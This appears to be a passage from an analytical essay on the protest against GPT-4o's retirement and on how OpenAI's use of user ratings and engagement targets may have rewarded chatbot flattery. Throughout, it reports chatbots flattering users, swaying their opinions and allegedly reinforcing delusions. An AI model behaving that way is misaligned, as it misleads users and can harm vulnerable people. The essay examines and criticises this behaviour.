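*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The two studies only partly support this, since many people complained about their work, their rights or the quality of the replacement.

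Present bias doesn't explain the protest well either. People who campaign to keep a model are mostly choosing for the coming weeks and months, so present bias shouldn't tilt their choice towards warmth. A present-biased user might enjoy GPT-4o tonight and still be relieved that OpenAI was taking it away, much as many smartphone users chose to limit their own app use. The protesters wanted to keep using it in the future, which looks like a stable preference.

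A post pleading for a chatbot's return could also come from dependence, or from a mistaken belief about how much good the chatbot had done the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, and such a post is evidence of the wanting. A chatbot that agrees with someone for months may also influence their opinion of it.

The protesters were a small and self-selected group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people glad to be rid of GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. GPT-4o was no longer the default by then, so the figure leaves out people who had liked it but did not seek it out. Still, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would be 800,000 people.

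OpenAI had now given way to vocal users twice, first over flattery and then over the loss of a warm model. It said that the second group's feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Users can choose these settings before a conversation begins, so the settings are closer to an advance preference than a thumbs-up is. But Wu notes that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could override a user's choice of model in the middle of an emotional conversation.

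### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI published a statement of its aims, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), three days before it replaced GPT-4o. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond "whether you liked the answer in the moment". The statement does not give the old or new weight on thumbs-up clicks.

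The statement also described intended behaviour that on-the-spot ratings might discourage. For example, if someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the question through rather than give her an answer. In Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude, conversations in which the chatbot risked taking over such decisions had above-average approval.

OpenAI's fuller policy is its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec includes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial, and a lonely user and a psychiatrist may disagree about whether an evening with a chatbot counts.

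The Spec's honesty rules apply more directly to flattery. A model may adapt its tone to cues from the user, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if she explicitly asks. It could therefore be gentle with a nervous caterer, but her nervousness should not affect its judgment of whether her plan makes money.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, which the company treats as a serious bug. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance improved from model to model, though a little of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe outside tests in which GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Such tests measure what a model does in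 a crisis, so they can't show whether its developers have stopped rewarding everyday flattery.

OpenAI still judges ChatGPT partly by whether users return. In its August 2025 statement, the company said that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" that October. He told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

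A more useful chatbot could meet that target honestly, but such targets can also let user approval shape the model even if developers remove it from training. In April 2025, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful, and released the one that did best with users. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single replies, and it favours any trait that raises the metric, including flattery.

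In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states call this a reckless pursuit of profit (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

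OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding to safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. The reply addresses protections more than the allegation about design. If the cases go far enough for the states to obtain internal records, those records might show how much weight OpenAI gave to thumbs-up clicks and what its A/B tests found.
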